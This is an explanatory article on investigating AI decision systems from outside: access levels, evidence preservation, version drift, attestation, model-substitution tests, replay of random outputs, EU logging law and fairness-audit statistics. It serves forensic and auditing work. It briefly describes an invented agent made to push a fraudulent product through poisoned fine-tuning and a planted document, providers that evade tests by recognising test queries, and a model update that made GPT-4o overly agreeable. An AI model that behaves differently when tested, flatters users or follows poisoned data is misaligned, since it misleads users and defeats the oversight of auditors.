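# Investigating AI decision systems without knowing their internal design

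## What it means to investigate an AI system without knowing its design

An AI decision system is a program that has learned from data how to make choices, such as whether to approve a loan, which videos to show next, when to brake, or what steps to take on a user's behalf. Nobody wrote out its rules, so nobody can look up the rule behind a given output, and the people it affects usually cannot see the program at all. Investigators can still study such systems from their behaviour and the records they leave, using methods from social science, machine learning research and digital forensics (the recovery and examination of evidence held on computers).

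In Austria, for example, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing as insufficient. Yet the data the agency disclosed to her showed very good creditworthiness, according to *ECJ*, a report on the German technology news site heise online. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken EU data protection law by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision, and the question of what it had to tell her went to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency used and how, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It could be appropriate to tell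 her how far different data would have changed the result.

Anyone investigating a refusal like this one has three things to find out. The first is what score the system returned, what data it used, and whether the operator acted on the score. The second is which inputs mattered, for example whether another address or a longer payment history would have changed the answer. The third is whether the system would do the same thing again, to her or to somebody like her.

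Stored records can often establish what a system did, but they cannot show which inputs mattered, because a log holds only the case that occurred and not the ones that would have gone differently. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, paired the questions investigators ask with the traces AI systems leave, and judged whether existing forensic techniques were adequate for each pair. They thought established techniques were sufficient to establish which actions a system performed, but that new ones were needed to link those actions to a user's input. These are expert judgements, not test results, but the gap they describe is why much of the field consists of experiments on the system itself. Rerunning a system may not reproduce the incident, however. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, point out that many AI systems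 can give different outputs for the same input, and that a provider may update or retire the model without notice between the incident and the investigation.

### What the investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations into three levels of access, which are also used here. With black-box access, the investigator sees only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside, such as response times. Grey-box access adds deployment records: logs, the prompts (text instructions) that a language model received, and traces of the actions it took. White-box access means having the model's internals, above all its weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), and ideally its training data and configuration. The levels describe what someone has access to in a given case, so the same company may have white-box access to one system and black-box access to another.

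In the running example, which is invented, a financial advisory firm deploys an AI assistant built on another company's language model. The assistant can consult a store of documents and carry out transactions. Over several weeks it starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, and it finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate what happened.

| Investigator | Access | Evidence in hand | What it supports |
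|---|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | White-box | Weights, training configuration, and the data used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | Links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples, with high confidence |
| The advisory firm | Grey-box | Logs, prompts, document store, records of tool use | A suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the recorded policy checks ran as configured; medium confidence |
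| An outside regulator | Black-box | Reported outputs and version names | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause remains open; low confidence, since the model has changed |

The confidence grades are part of the example's story, not measurements. The example does illustrate a difficulty in real cases, where the party that first notices the harm often doesn't hold the evidence that would best explain it.

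Other writers use "grey-box" differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean limited access to a model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs or its activations (intermediate values). In *Towards AI forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2023), it means a compiled program whose memory use the investigator can watch. Neither definition covers an enterprise that has complete logs but cannot inspect the model, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the most common situation in practice.

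An investigator may also have only some kinds of access, such as the weights without the training data, or the logs without the prompts. Charnock and colleagues therefore describe access to the model, information about it and time to study it as separate quantities. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) likewise put documentation, code and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. The paper's title is one position in a continuing debate about how much investigators can learn from queries alone.

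### Access and method are separate matters

A method is architecture-independent if it needs no knowledge of the system's internal structure, even when its user has that knowledge. A bank that holds every weight of its own scoring model can still test it as an outsider would, by raising an applicant's recorded income by €5,000, resubmitting the file and noting the new score. The bank may prefer this test because it will also run on the model it retired last year and on a supplier's competing product, and a regulator without the weights can repeat it. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) write that perhaps the key benefit of testing from outside is that the auditor does not have to devise a new test when developers change the architecture.

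Conversely, an investigator can have restricted access and still use a method that depends on the system's architecture. Schneider and Breitinger imagine a drone that films football matches and that somebody has trained to drop on one player, whom it recognises by her shirt number. Their investigator has no source code or training data and can see only the values in the drone's memory as it processes images. But the analysis assumes that those values come from a layered image-recognition network with standard types of layer.

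Cen and Alur say the benefit they describe holds only if the system's inputs and outputs keep the same type. A test that feeds altered loan files to a scoring model will still work after the model is completely rebuilt, but it has no equivalent for a car. A system's inputs and outputs therefore matter more to an outside investigator than how it is built.

### Four kinds of system

A classifier takes one case, such as an applicant's file, and returns one answer, such as a score or a yes or no. Because each case stands by itself, an investigator can change one entry and submit the case again. Even for a classifier, it can be hard to define where the system ends. Cen and Alur describe a hiring tool that sorts an application into a job category, passes it to the scoring model for that category and then applies a cut-off to the score. From outside, these steps look like a single system. New York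 City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools that have not had a recent bias audit, but Cen and Alur observe that its rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process around it.

A recommender takes a user's history and returns a ranked list. An investigator can rarely call one item on the list a mistake, and the effects that matter tend to be patterns across many lists. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017 Facebook's News Feed gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. No user could have discovered that from her own feed. Every click also becomes part of the history used to produce the next list, so an investigator changes a test account by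 using it.

A controller works in a loop with a physical environment. It takes in sensor readings and steers or brakes in response, and each action changes the next readings. An investigator who changes one reading cannot hold the later ones fixed, because the vehicle is somewhere else after the first different action. The evidence is therefore a sequence of readings and actions. Staeves and colleagues list documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board's inquiry into the 2018 crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The documents include a table of speeds, object classifications and predictions, which is a partial record of the loop.

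A language-model agent takes in text and produces text, but in between it can call tools (programs that search, edit files or move money), read documents and write to a memory that later sessions draw on. The financial assistant described above is an agent. Its "decision" is a chain of actions, and the cause may be a document that somebody planted in its store weeks earlier. The model is also only part of the system. Staeves and colleagues note that even when users think they are dealing directly with a model such as ChatGPT, other software checks the input and processes the output, so a strange reply may not come from the model.

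### Forensics, auditing and explanation

The same test can serve a forensic investigation, an audit or an explanation, but these differ in where the work starts and what scrutiny the result has to withstand.

Forensics starts from an incident. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say its findings must withstand external challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute, so it requires things that ordinary debugging does not, such as a chain of custody, which records who held each piece of evidence and what they did with it. Cen and Alur define auditing as systematic evaluation against predetermined criteria. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also distinguish the two by timing and place auditing before deployment, which seems too narrow. Cen and Alur include retrospective audits, some of them in response to specific events, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*,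 want serious incidents to trigger fresh reviews. The two are better distinguished by their starting point, since an auditor checks whether a system meets a given criterion, while a forensic investigator tries to explain how a given event came about. Schneider and Breitinger draw a related contrast with software testing, which checks a system against requirements the tester already knows, whereas their investigator looks for requirements that an attacker may have built in.

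Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the surrounding software and the users' behaviour all change. A forensic finding does not go out of date in this way because it concerns an event at a particular time, though the evidence for it may well disappear.

An explanation gives the reason a system produced a particular output, and it succeeds if the person receiving it can understand it and act on it. Much of the forensic toolkit comes from explanation research, but according to Staeves and colleagues, nobody has yet evaluated these techniques for their forensic value. Most of them need valid input data, which an investigator may not have. The uncertainty of their results is also unknown, which makes them hard to defend in court.

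In the Austrian dispute, the agency owed its customer an explanation. A regulator who wanted to know whether the agency scores men and women the same way would need an audit. If somebody had tampered with the customer's file, finding out who did it and when would require forensics.

The phrase "AI forensics" can also mean using AI to help with ordinary forensic work, such as sorting through seized files, which is a separate subject.

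### Where the methods come from

The oldest source of this approach is the audit study from social science. Researchers send employers or landlords pairs of applications that match in everything except one trait, such as the race that a name suggests, and compare the replies. They learn how the employer or landlord behaves without access to anyone's reasoning. Researchers later adapted the idea to online platforms. In what Cen and Alur call a "sock puppet" audit, a program impersonates users and records how the platform responds.

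Cen and Alur think software is better suited to this kind of testing than people are. To test a firm's human recruiters openly, an auditor would have to gather them all and give them applications, and the recruiters could misreport whom they would hire. An auditor can send a program as many queries as they like. Cen and Alur also describe the results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the auditor tests the deployed system and it behaves the same way under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, ran software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

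A second line of work came from machine learning. From the mid-2010s, researchers published explanation methods that work on any model because they need only its outputs. The best known are LIME and the methods that use Shapley values.

Forensic research on AI is more recent. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, named the field and first defined it as the tools, techniques and protocols for handling digital evidence about failures in AI systems. They wanted investigators to establish what sequence of events led to a failure, whether anyone had acted maliciously, who was responsible and whether anyone could have prevented it. They also wanted the findings to meet the Daubert guidelines, which US courts apply to expert evidence. Under these guidelines, courts consider whether a procedure is testable, has a known error rate, has been published and peer reviewed,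 and is generally accepted by scientists.

Later researchers have found the definition too narrow. Schneider and Breitinger turned to systems that are "malicious by design", meaning that the builder intended the harm. Staeves and colleagues object that an AI system can hold evidence even if it has not failed, for instance when a criminal has used it as a tool.

### The order of work

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's procedure, the investigator first establishes what access is available, because that determines which claims the evidence can later support. The investigator then lists the evidence within reach and collects it, starting with what decays fastest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer this sequence as an initial framework, and nobody has yet evaluated it across a body of real investigations.

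Staeves and colleagues would usually start a case with ordinary documents, such as policies, audit results and version histories, and often leave the model itself until last, because no reliable method exists for analysing it. An investigator can follow this advice and still secure the short-lived records on the first day, because that step mainly concerns collecting evidence, while their advice concerns analysing it. The Uber inquiry supports their approach to some extent. Of the 30 AI-related items they found in its public files, only four recorded what the vehicle sensed or what its software put out, and most of the others were policies and procedures. But this is one case, and a crash with a human safety driver at the wheel will produce many documents about the driver.

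Once the evidence is safe, the investigator sends test queries to measure how the system behaves, then tries to trace the disputed decision to its inputs. Both steps depend on the kind of system. The investigator uses altered files for a classifier, test accounts for a recommender, simulated drives for a controller, and replayed conversations and tool calls for an agent. Any tool that the conclusions depend on should first have found the right answer on a system where the answer is already known. The investigator then reports each finding with the confidence that the available access allows. If the evidence is insufficient, Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise asking the provider for more and, if that fails, documenting the gap.

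## Preserving the evidence and identifying the system

Some evidence about an AI decision disappears within moments, so an investigator has to decide quickly what to copy first. Other evidence stays for years on the servers of a company that may not share it. An investigator who plans to send test queries also has to establish whether the system answering them is the same one that made the disputed decision.

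### What to collect first

Investigators of ordinary computers follow an "order of volatility", starting with the data that disappears soonest. They copy memory before the hard disk, and archives last. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar nine-level order for AI systems.

| Level | Evidence | Chance of recovering it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory: the model's working state on the graphics chips | Very low, unless someone installed recording tools beforehand |
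| 2 | Assembled context window: everything the model received for one request | Good only if the operator logged or intercepted it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Good only if capture was already running |
| 4 | Host memory: the state of the serving and agent software | Possible in principle, but tools are immature |
| 5 | Serving logs: requests, responses and routing decisions | Good if logging was on |
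| 6 | Retrieval store: the documents the system searches | Good, but the contents keep changing |
| 7 | Agent memory and records of tool calls | Good if the agent software keeps them |
| 8 | Model weights and checkpoints (saved versions) | Easy for whoever holds them, impossible for others |
| 9 | Training data and records of how the developer built the model | Stable, but usually only the developer has them |

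A user who saves a chatbot conversation has only part of what the model received. The model also received the operator's system prompt (its standing instructions) and any documents the software retrieved. If nobody logged these, an investigator cannot later check whether one of them caused the reply.

The evidence at the bottom of the table lasts longest and is often the best for explaining a cause such as poisoned training data, but it usually stays with the developer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this mismatch the "volatility reachability inversion". The evidence at the top is almost as hard to get, because it survives only if somebody set up recording in advance.

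The right ranking depends on the case. If an operator deletes its agent records after a week but rarely edits its document store, the agent records should come first. A credit-scoring model has no context window. The nearest equivalent is the set of values it received about the applicant, which the agency may overwrite when it next updates her file. Weights are stable only for the company that holds them, and outsiders can suddenly lose the ability to query a particular version.

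### Silent updates

In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update and withdrew it within four days, but the model's name never changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) observe in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Later that year, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators opened proceedings, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

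Developers can request a dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI documents as fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis checked this using system_fingerprint, a code OpenAI attaches to responses to identify the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, they repeatedly sent one prompt with identical settings to six model names and collected 69,600 codes. The most stable dated version returned 37 different codes, and another returned 163. Even for the most stable version, the most common code appeared in only 18.8% of responses. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

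These results show that a dated name does not fix the configuration, but the model's behaviour may not have changed each time, since OpenAI has never documented exactly what the code covers. Evidence from outputs suggests that noticeable changes are much rarer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (individual models offered by particular companies) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which users might expect to be more stable. Two providers told the researchers they could not share details, and two others did not reply, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real.

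### What an outsider can save

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators without inside access to keep complete inputs and outputs, their timing and any version name the service reports, and to ask the provider early for anything more. The file should also include the settings sent with each request and the raw response, because the response may contain fields that turn out to matter later.

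The investigator can also compute a cryptographic hash of the transcript, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and lodge the hash with a third party. If the transcript still produces the same hash later, that proves nobody has edited it since the hash was lodged, but not that the service wrote the text.

It also helps to collect a baseline on the first day by recording a few hundred responses to a fixed set of prompts. If the provider later says that nothing has changed, the investigator can repeat the prompts and statistically compare the new responses with the old ones. Without a baseline, there may be nothing to compare them with, particularly if the model's weights are secret.

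### What version attestation would record

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that the field lacks a basic tool they call model version attestation. It would be a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving software that produced it. A version name printed on a response falls well short of this, because the reader has to trust the provider that it is accurate.

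The leading proposal relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine and can sign statements about the software it is running. The process has three steps:

1. When the service starts, it hashes the model files and compares them with expected values. In the design in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the expected values are part of the attested software itself, and the model loads only if the weights, configuration and tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) all match.
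2. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement that combines the model's hash with the input, the system prompt and the output, as *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes.
3. An investigator checks the signature and compares the hash with the one on record for the version in question. This does not require seeing the weights.

Researchers have published several such designs, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports no production service that certifies each output in this way. Getting providers to adopt the system seems to be a larger obstacle than speed. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model with and without the protected hardware. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected hardware reduced total output by less than 3%, although it increased the wait for the first word by 16%. Ristea and Mavroudis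 note that the system offers no protection against a provider who controls the whole attestation infrastructure. Investigators also cannot apply it to an incident that happened before the provider adopted it.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

Without attestation, the investigator has to infer a model's identity from its outputs. The same model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so comparing single answers does not work. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares collections of answers with a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source.

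1. Choose a set of prompts and collect several answers to each from both the service and a reference, using the same settings. The reference can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date.
2. Measure how similar two answers to a prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). Treating each word as a token, "The loan was refused" and "The loan was approved" match in three positions.
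3. Take the average similarity within the reference set, add the average within the service's set, and subtract twice the average between the sets. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. If answers share 20 tokens on average within each set but only 14 between sets, the result is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12.
4. To see whether chance could explain that figure, pool the answers, divide them at random into two new sets and recalculate. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a result as large as the real one, conclude that the sources differ.

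In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a real difference about three times in four. The differences included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same model.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, accepting either 16-bit or 32-bit precision as faithful. Eleven failed, and some differed from Meta's published weights more than an entirely different model would have. Every Perplexity endpoint failed and every Together.ai endpoint passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. No audit cost more than a dollar.

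Those services have long since changed, so the results are now useful mainly as proof that an outsider can run such a check. The test cannot identify the cause of a failure, which might be quantization, different software or another model. It can be adapted to other kinds of output. *AgentProv* (2026), for example, compares which tools an agent's model chooses instead of its text.

### What defeats the tests

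Cai and colleagues tested whether the available methods could catch a provider secretly substituting a cheaper model. Asking the model its name failed because the provider can use a system prompt to make it give a different one. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than guessing when the substitute was a quantized copy. Quantization also barely changed benchmark scores. On one general-knowledge test, a Llama model scored 78.2% at full precision and 77.8% after quantization. The equality test lost nearly all its power when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the quantized copy.

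An honest provider can also appear to be using a different model, because companies choose different settings for randomness, penalise repetition or add a system prompt, often without saying so, and these choices change the text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes an alternative test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. It ranks that answer among many from a local copy of the claimed model, and if the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. But in *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that once they adjusted this test and the equality test to tolerate a realistic range of honest settings, neither could detect a service that substituted 10% of its short answers, even with 200 requests.

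Their own method starts by running the claimed model locally and measuring how surprising each returned answer is. For the token at position t, let s be its surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it), H the surprisal the model would produce there on average, and σ² the variance. The score for the whole answer is

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

The next step is to find the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's choices are) at which the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings, which shift all the answers together. Answers from a substitute model tend to remain outliers, so the final step is to count the scores above 3 and compare the count with a threshold worked out from honest configurations.

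On 26 honest endpoints, the method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. However, it almost never detected the previous release of the same model when that release came from the developer's own platform and gave long answers. In most audits, it also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt, so an alarm is a reason to investigate further, not proof of cheating. The method needs the claimed model's weights, so it can't be used when those weights are secret.

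Chauvin and colleagues use log probabilities for continuous monitoring. These are scores that some services return for the most likely next tokens. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and compare the average scores over time. This can detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the equality test. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned these scores. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It searches for prompts to which two different first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a small change in the model visibly shifts the answers.

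Identifying the model correctly may not establish how the system performs. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a check by a fingerprinting tool, which matches answers to a database of known models. In a trial with known answers, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers could not determine why. An investigator should therefore include prompts that resemble the disputed case, since a match on general questions may not hold for that case.

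A provider who recognises the test queries can defeat any of these tests by using the genuine model only for those queries. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that testers would have to make their queries look like ordinary traffic and send them from varied accounts and locations.

### Replaying a system that gives random outputs

Even if the investigator finds the right version and sends it the prompt that caused the harm, the harmful reply may not appear again. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability. Fixing the random seed (the number that starts the random sequence) or setting the temperature to zero removes only that source of variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how servers process several users' requests together, and how the size of the group can change the way the hardware rounds its calculations, and therefore the reply. When Cai and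 colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with random choice switched off, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the effect is negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, so borderline choices are the hardest to reproduce. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats exact replay as an engineering problem that providers could solve, but an outsider can't install the necessary software on a provider's servers.

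An outsider therefore has to repeat the prompt many times. If a harmful reply occurs 2% of the time, the chance that it never appears in 50 replays is 0.98^50, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, an investigator needs 149 replays, the smallest n for which 0.98^n ≤ 0.05. If the reply occurs once in a thousand times, the investigator needs 2,995.

This calculation assumes that the replays are independent and that the rate stays the same. Caching can break the first assumption, because a service that reuses stored answers may return one answer 149 times. Gao and colleagues note that at least one provider, Fireworks AI, disclosed caching of this kind. An update breaks the second assumption, and 149 harmless replies from a new version are not reliable evidence about the old one. It makes sense to run an identity test before and after the replays. Drawing conclusions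 about the true rate from a given number of harmful replies requires confidence intervals, which belong to the measurement of behaviour.

Attestation would not make replay easier. As *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains, a signed record can tie an output to a particular state of the system, but the system might still have produced a different output from that state. A good record of the original event can therefore be more useful than any number of replays.

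### What EU law requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep such records. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must support automatic logging throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. An investigator who arrives later may find that a company has lawfully deleted them.

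Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. Before informing the authorities, a provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it takes on the reporting duty itself.

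Most of these duties do not apply yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a European leasing trade body, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Stand-alone systems include AI used in employment and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The logging rules will therefore not apply to a credit agency like the one in the Austrian case until December 2027.

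It is less certain when Article 73 will take practical effect. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the Act still generally applies from 2 August 2026, and that the Omnibus postpones only particular duties and types of system. But Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems, whose main obligations have been postponed, so it may have little effect before December 2027. The Act also does not define version attestation, so a company could keep every log the law requires and still be unable to prove which version of a model made a decision.

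## Measuring behaviour with test queries

Before testing a suspicion such as "this agency treats women worse than men", an investigator must decide what counts as worse and which applicants to compare. The result is a number with a margin of error, and it depends on those decisions as well as on the system.

### From a suspicion to a number

The simplest measure is the difference in approval rates, which researchers call the demographic parity gap:

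gap = P(approved | man) − P(approved | woman)

Comparing approval rates between groups requires only the system's outputs, but it ignores whether each approval was correct. An investigator who knows which applicants went on to repay can compare approval rates among those applicants alone, a measure called equal opportunity. Other measures suit systems that return a score and leave the cut-off to someone else. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a system's scores rank people within each group using the AUC, the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It then subtracts one group's AUC from the other's.

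A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. A lending system might approve men and women at the same rate, yet be much worse at predicting which women will repay. The investigator should choose the measure before sending any queries, because picking the one with the most alarming result afterwards makes a false alarm more likely. Comparing many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) audit several groups at once and report the largest gap between any two. Four groups give six comparisons. If these were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 26%.

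The gap also depends on the population. Suppose a lender's approval rate among applicants under 30 is ten percentage points higher for men than for women, while older men and women are approved at the same rate. The overall gap is three points if applicants under 30 make up 30% of both the men and the women, and six points if they make up 60%. The queries should therefore resemble the cases that the system judges, but such cases can be hard to obtain. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, note that medical records and job applications are sensitive, that public test sets may not represent the users, and that every query to a commercial service costs money. Many researchers instead use hand-written templates, changing only the group that a sentence mentions. Hartmann and colleagues consider these useful for controlled tests but often unrealistic,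 so a gap found with templates may not exist in ordinary use.

### Separate cases and matched pairs

Suppose an investigator submits 400 real applications from men and 400 from women, and the system approves 60% of the men and 50% of the women. The gap is 10 points. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.069

or 6.9 points, so the data are compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 3 to 17 points.

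Now suppose the investigator instead takes 400 applications and submits each one twice, once marked "man" and once marked "woman", with everything else the same. The results might look like this:

| | Woman's version approved | Woman's version refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Man's version approved** | 190 | 50 |
| **Man's version refused** | 10 | 150 |

The system again approves 60% of the men's versions (240) and 50% of the women's (200). In 50 pairs only the man's version succeeded, and in 10 only the woman's, so the gap is (50 − 10) / 400, or 10 points. The margin is now

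1.96 × √(50 + 10 − (50 − 10)² / 400) / 400 = 0.037

or 3.7 points. With separate cases, one group may happen to include more applicants with strong files, and the margin has to allow for that. In a matched pair, both versions have the same file.

Separate cases show how often the system approves the men and women who actually apply, including the effect of any differences in their incomes or jobs, while matched pairs show whether the recorded sex itself changes the decision. A lender that ignores sex but penalises part-time work could have a large gap in approval rates with separate cases and none with matched pairs. The reverse can also happen if a lender marks women down for their sex but the women who apply have stronger files. A regulator may need both results, since laws can cover direct discrimination as well as neutral rules that disadvantage one group.

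Comparing pairs isolates the effect of an attribute only if the two members of each pair match in everything else. Ajarra and Basu prove that if an investigator pairs each man with a different woman, the average difference within pairs equals the ordinary gap between the groups, however the investigator forms the pairs. This is because averaging the differences always gives the same result as subtracting one group's average from the other's.

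Pairs of test queries that are meant to differ in only one respect can be unrealistic. Changing "woman" to "man" on an application that mentions maternity leave or a women's college creates an unlikely applicant, and the system's answer may reflect the odd combination. If the investigator changes those details as well, the pair differs in more than one respect. Similarly, a first name used to suggest a group may also suggest age or social class. Investigators can discard the implausible pairs and see whether the result changes, or ask people who know the real files whether they can pick out the altered ones.

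### How many queries a test needs

The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many queries. To measure the gap in the example to within two points, an investigator would need about 4,710 separate cases per group, or 9,420 queries. With matched pairs and the same rate of disagreement, about 1,345 pairs would be enough, or 2,690 queries.

The size of the smaller group largely determines the margin of error. With 700 men and 100 women, 800 queries give a margin of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for 400 of each. An investigator can reduce the margin by sampling more heavily from the smaller group.

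The simple formula for a confidence interval is unreliable for rare events. If an investigator replays a prompt 149 times and gets three harmful replies, the estimated rate is 2%, but the formula gives a range that starts below zero. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, runs from 0.7% to 5.8%.

If a system's outputs are partly random, the two files in a matched pair can also get different answers by chance. Submitting some files twice unchanged shows how often this happens. If chance were the only cause, the differences should favour each group about equally often, and a split as uneven as 50 to 10 would occur less than once in a million tests.

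In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that more queries and computing power improved audit estimates more than access to a classifier's internals did. They trained neural networks to estimate the approval gap of 1,650 small classifiers. They varied the number of queries from 4 to 100 per classifier, the size of the auditing network and its access to the classifier's internals. The classifiers had only five inputs and artificial data, so the exact trade-off may not apply to a commercial system.

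### Random and adaptive queries

The examples so far assume the investigator picks cases at random within each group. An adaptive method instead uses earlier answers to choose the next query. If a lender approves everyone above some income, an investigator can find the cut-off among 1,000 incomes with about ten queries, by halving the remaining range each time.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, began the theoretical study of adaptive fairness audits. In their approach, the auditor keeps track of all the models that fit the answers so far and asks about cases on which those models disagree. They demonstrated it only with linear models on small datasets, according to Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*

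Hartmann and colleagues adapted the idea to language models that score text:

1. Query a small sample from each group.
2. Fit two surrogate models (simpler models that imitate the system), both roughly consistent with the answers so far. One has the largest possible gap between groups and the other the smallest.
3. Treat the range between those two gaps as the remaining uncertainty.
4. Query the cases on which the surrogates disagree most, then repeat until the range is narrow enough.

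Over 20 runs, they compared this with stratified sampling, which draws cases at random from each group. The table shows how many queries each method needed to bring its average error in the AUC gap below a target.

| System under test | Target error | Adaptive | Stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector with planted bias | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate-speech detector with planted bias | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
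| GPT-4.1-mini guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, came from a detector that the researchers had deliberately made very biased. The figure for stratified sampling was also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652. On the commercial model with the looser target, the adaptive method saved less than a third of the queries. The researchers could tell when the error had fallen far enough because they knew the true gap. A real auditor would have to rely on the range between the two surrogates, which could be misleading if neither imitates the system well. In these tests, the surrogates became reliable only after 500 to 750 queries, though the method can rank useful queries before then. The method also needs a large pool of cases with known correct answers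 and group membership.

Whether adaptive queries can help depends on how much one answer reveals about others. Ajarra and Basu measure this with a "star number", adapted from learning theory. It is roughly the size of the largest set of queries for which any one of a possible model's answers could change without changing the rest. The number is small for an income cut-off, because each answer determines many others. If it is infinite, their theory does not guarantee that choosing queries adaptively helps.

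### What an audit of a flexible model can certify

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved that, in the extreme case where a model can produce any pattern of answers, no strategy for choosing queries gives a better guarantee than random sampling with the right number of cases from each group.
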